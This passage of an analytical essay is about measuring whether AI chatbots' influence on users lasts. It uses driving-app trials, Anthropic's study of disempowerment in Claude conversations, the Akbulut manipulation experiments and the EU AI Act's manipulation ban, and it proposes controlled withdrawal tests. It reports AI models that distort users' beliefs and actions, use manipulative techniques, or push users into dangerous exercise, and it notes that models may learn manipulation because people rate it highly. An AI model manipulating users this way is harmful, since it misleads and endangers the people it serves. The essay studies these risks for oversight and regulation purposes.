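Estimates of harm need the same caution. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in 1 in 1,300 conversations and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Sharma and colleagues note that ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week and Claude's rates applied, about 600,000 conversations a week would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

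That is a large number, but it is a count of risky conversations, not of people harmed. ChatGPT's rate may also differ from Claude's, and one person may account for many of the conversations. The scale is a good reason to measure small effects carefully, but it isn't evidence that those effects occur.

### Drivers who wanted to change

Drivers in these trials had volunteered, and few people object in principle to driving more safely. In the 2021 Snapshot trial, nearly everyone who answered when asked agreed to cut their phone use. This evidence therefore applies best to AI services that help people do something they already want to do, such as study or exercise. It doesn't show that a score could push people towards a goal they reject.

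The chatbot experiments partly fill this gap, because participants had not asked the model to change their minds. But the researchers paid participants and required a minimum number of exchanges, whereas ordinary users can stop at any time. Willingness is also only partial protection, because people can share a goal in the moment and regret it later, as some of the Claude users did.

Conversation also differs from scoring. A driving app can report that someone braked hard six times, but it can't respond when the driver blames traffic. A chatbot can discuss that explanation, though it usually has only the user's account of what happened. There is no good way to estimate a chatbot's effect from a driving app's. The driving studies are mainly useful for showing how to measure influence without mistaking selection, seasonal changes or enthusiasm for an effect.

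### A service that never stops

A more serious objection is that lasting change may hardly matter when people keep using the service. An insurer's rating period lasts a few months, but many people use a chatbot every day for years. Its influence can stay strong even if each conversation's effect soon fades.

Suppose that each contact brings the effect back to full strength, after which it halves every *h* days until the next contact *n* days later. As a share of full strength, the average effect is

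$$\text{average effect} = \frac{1-2^{-n/h}}{(n/h)\ln 2}$$

| Time between contacts | Effect halves every 2 days | Effect halves every 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 85% | 98% |
| 1 week | 38% | 89% |
| 30 days | 10% | 63% |

An effect that halves every two days would have a persistence ratio of about 0.1 over a month without contact, but daily users would constantly feel 85% of it. The three-week column roughly matches how political opinions faded in the persuasion experiment.

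Real influence could be weaker than this if people start to ignore a familiar message, because later contacts would then no longer restore the full effect. It could also be stronger if repeated contacts build on one another, as the letters seem to have done in the home energy experiments.

For services in daily use, the size of the effect during use usually matters more than the persistence ratio. The ratio still matters when people leave or lose access, and it helps show whether they learned something or just came to depend on the service.

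### When an effect should fade

A high persistence ratio is good when a service is meant to teach a useful skill, such as safer driving or algebra. If the improvement disappears when the service ends, the service has not taught people that skill.

It is better for the effects of manipulation to fade than to last, but fading doesn't undo what people did in the meantime, such as paying for a bad investment. A low ratio for beliefs is therefore reassuring only if the researchers also counted irreversible actions.

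Sometimes it hardly matters whether an effect lasts. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when people can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, since that skill isn't essential to seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. By the same reasoning, a medication reminder that works only while it is switched on can still be good, as long as it is reliable.

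Companies may not want the most desirable pattern, in which benefits last after people stop using the product. A tutoring company, for example, earns more from students who depend on its tutor than from students who no longer need it. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask for evidence of lasting benefits instead of relying on usage and satisfaction figures.

### Tests for lasting influence

The driving studies suggest four steps that developers could take, or regulators could require, before anyone makes claims about an AI service's lasting influence.

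The developer needs a control group whose behaviour it records in the same way. It can test a new feature, such as memory of past conversations or daily notifications, by withholding it from a random group of users. Testing a whole chatbot is harder, because people who don't use it leave no records. Researchers would have to recruit people, randomly give some of them access and survey everyone.

In a planned withdrawal period, the developer would then turn the feature off for a random half of the people who had it and leave it on for the rest. Comparing both halves with the control group would show how much of the effect lasts and how much continued use adds. Measuring after a week, a month and three months would show whether the effect fades quickly or slowly.

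Large services have enough users to detect even small effects. With the usual 80% chance of success at P < 0.05, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the difference between groups in standard deviations. If a feature changes behaviour by 0.1 standard deviations and half of that remains after withdrawal, the test needs about 6,300 people per group. If only a quarter remains, it needs about 25,000. This would be a very large driving trial but a tiny share of a popular chatbot's users. The main cost would be surveys, because the company's logs don't cover what people do elsewhere.

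Some features are risky to remove. People may be attached to a companion chatbot, and a filter that blocks advice on self-harm should stay on for everyone. If a new feature's benefit is uncertain, the company can instead introduce it later for some users, although this comparison measures only the effect while people are using the feature.

The results should also include outcomes that the company did not optimise. Studies of drivers should report crashes as well as harsh braking, and studies of students should report scores on tests taken without the tutor as well as practice scores. For personal advice, researchers could ask people a month later what they did and whether they regret it. Counting manipulative phrases is not enough, because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds or behaviour.

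Finally, the developer should report results for separate groups of users as well as the overall average. In the Claude study, the potential for harm was concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and about 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. An average over all users, many of whom want help with code or spreadsheets, could easily hide serious harm to this group. The developer should choose the groups in advance to limit false alarms.

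### What the EU ban covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a violation requires all of the following:

- a company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
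- these techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently
- the result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so

Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An AI system can manipulate people without anyone intending it to. The Commission notes that a model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate it higher when it uses them. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that leads users into dangerous exercise, such as training without rest or water. The chatbot could be illegal even if the company meant it to improve people's health, provided the harm was foreseeable and the company had not taken suitable precautions.

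Ordinary persuasion remains legal. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Commission describes lawful persuasion as appealing to reason and emotions while also explaining the system's objectives and how it works. Recital 29 of the Act adds that lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. A driving app that openly tries to reduce speeding would almost certainly be allowed.

The ban is poorly suited to preventing small effects on many people. The Commission considers the number of people affected when it judges whether harm is significant, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be "material and significant". A chatbot that moved ten million people's opinions by one point each would probably not violate the ban, while one that pushed a single vulnerable user towards self-harm could. Repeated small influences on the same person are more likely to count, because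 the Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time.

Akbulut and colleagues used a lower threshold than the EU's "significant harm" because they could not ethically cause serious harm in an experiment. They also argued that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

The Act's ban on social scoring could also apply to driving data. The Commission's examples of social behaviour include whether a person obeys traffic rules. Using a driving score to price car insurance keeps the data in a related setting, so it is probably lawful if the price is proportionate. Using the same score to refuse welfare benefits would be much harder to defend. Even for insurance, drivers need to know where their data will go, as the General Motors case showed.

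The Commission encourages companies to be open about how their systems work, give users control and follow good industry practice. These recommendations don't include using a control group or checking on users after they stop using a system. The guidelines are also non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). A 2026 amendment to the AI Act added two bans, but they concern intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review.

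### What AI companies publish

Google released some of its manipulation results with Gemini 3 Pro, and the paper by Akbulut and colleagues added the methods, more countries and data on how often the model tried to manipulate people. The paper is unusually useful because it measures people's behaviour against a control group. A second survey some weeks later would also have tested whether the influence lasted.

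Anthropic's study of Claude used real conversations instead of an experiment. Among conversations on which users gave feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. People may have come to trust chatbots more, or different people may have started giving feedback. Privacy rules limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, so they could not follow users over time.

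According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), the company let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR each analyse about 250,000 conversations in 2026. The Stanford team found that people handed Claude consequential tasks in over half of the conversations but directed the work themselves in nearly three-quarters. The researchers could publish results inconvenient for Anthropic.

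However, they never saw the conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one, and they received only the totals for each category. This protects users but makes misclassified conversations hard to catch. Anthropic writes that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs".

An outside team testing for lasting influence would need to follow consenting users over several months and have the company switch a feature on or off for some of them at random. Neither was possible in the pilot, which analysed past conversations.
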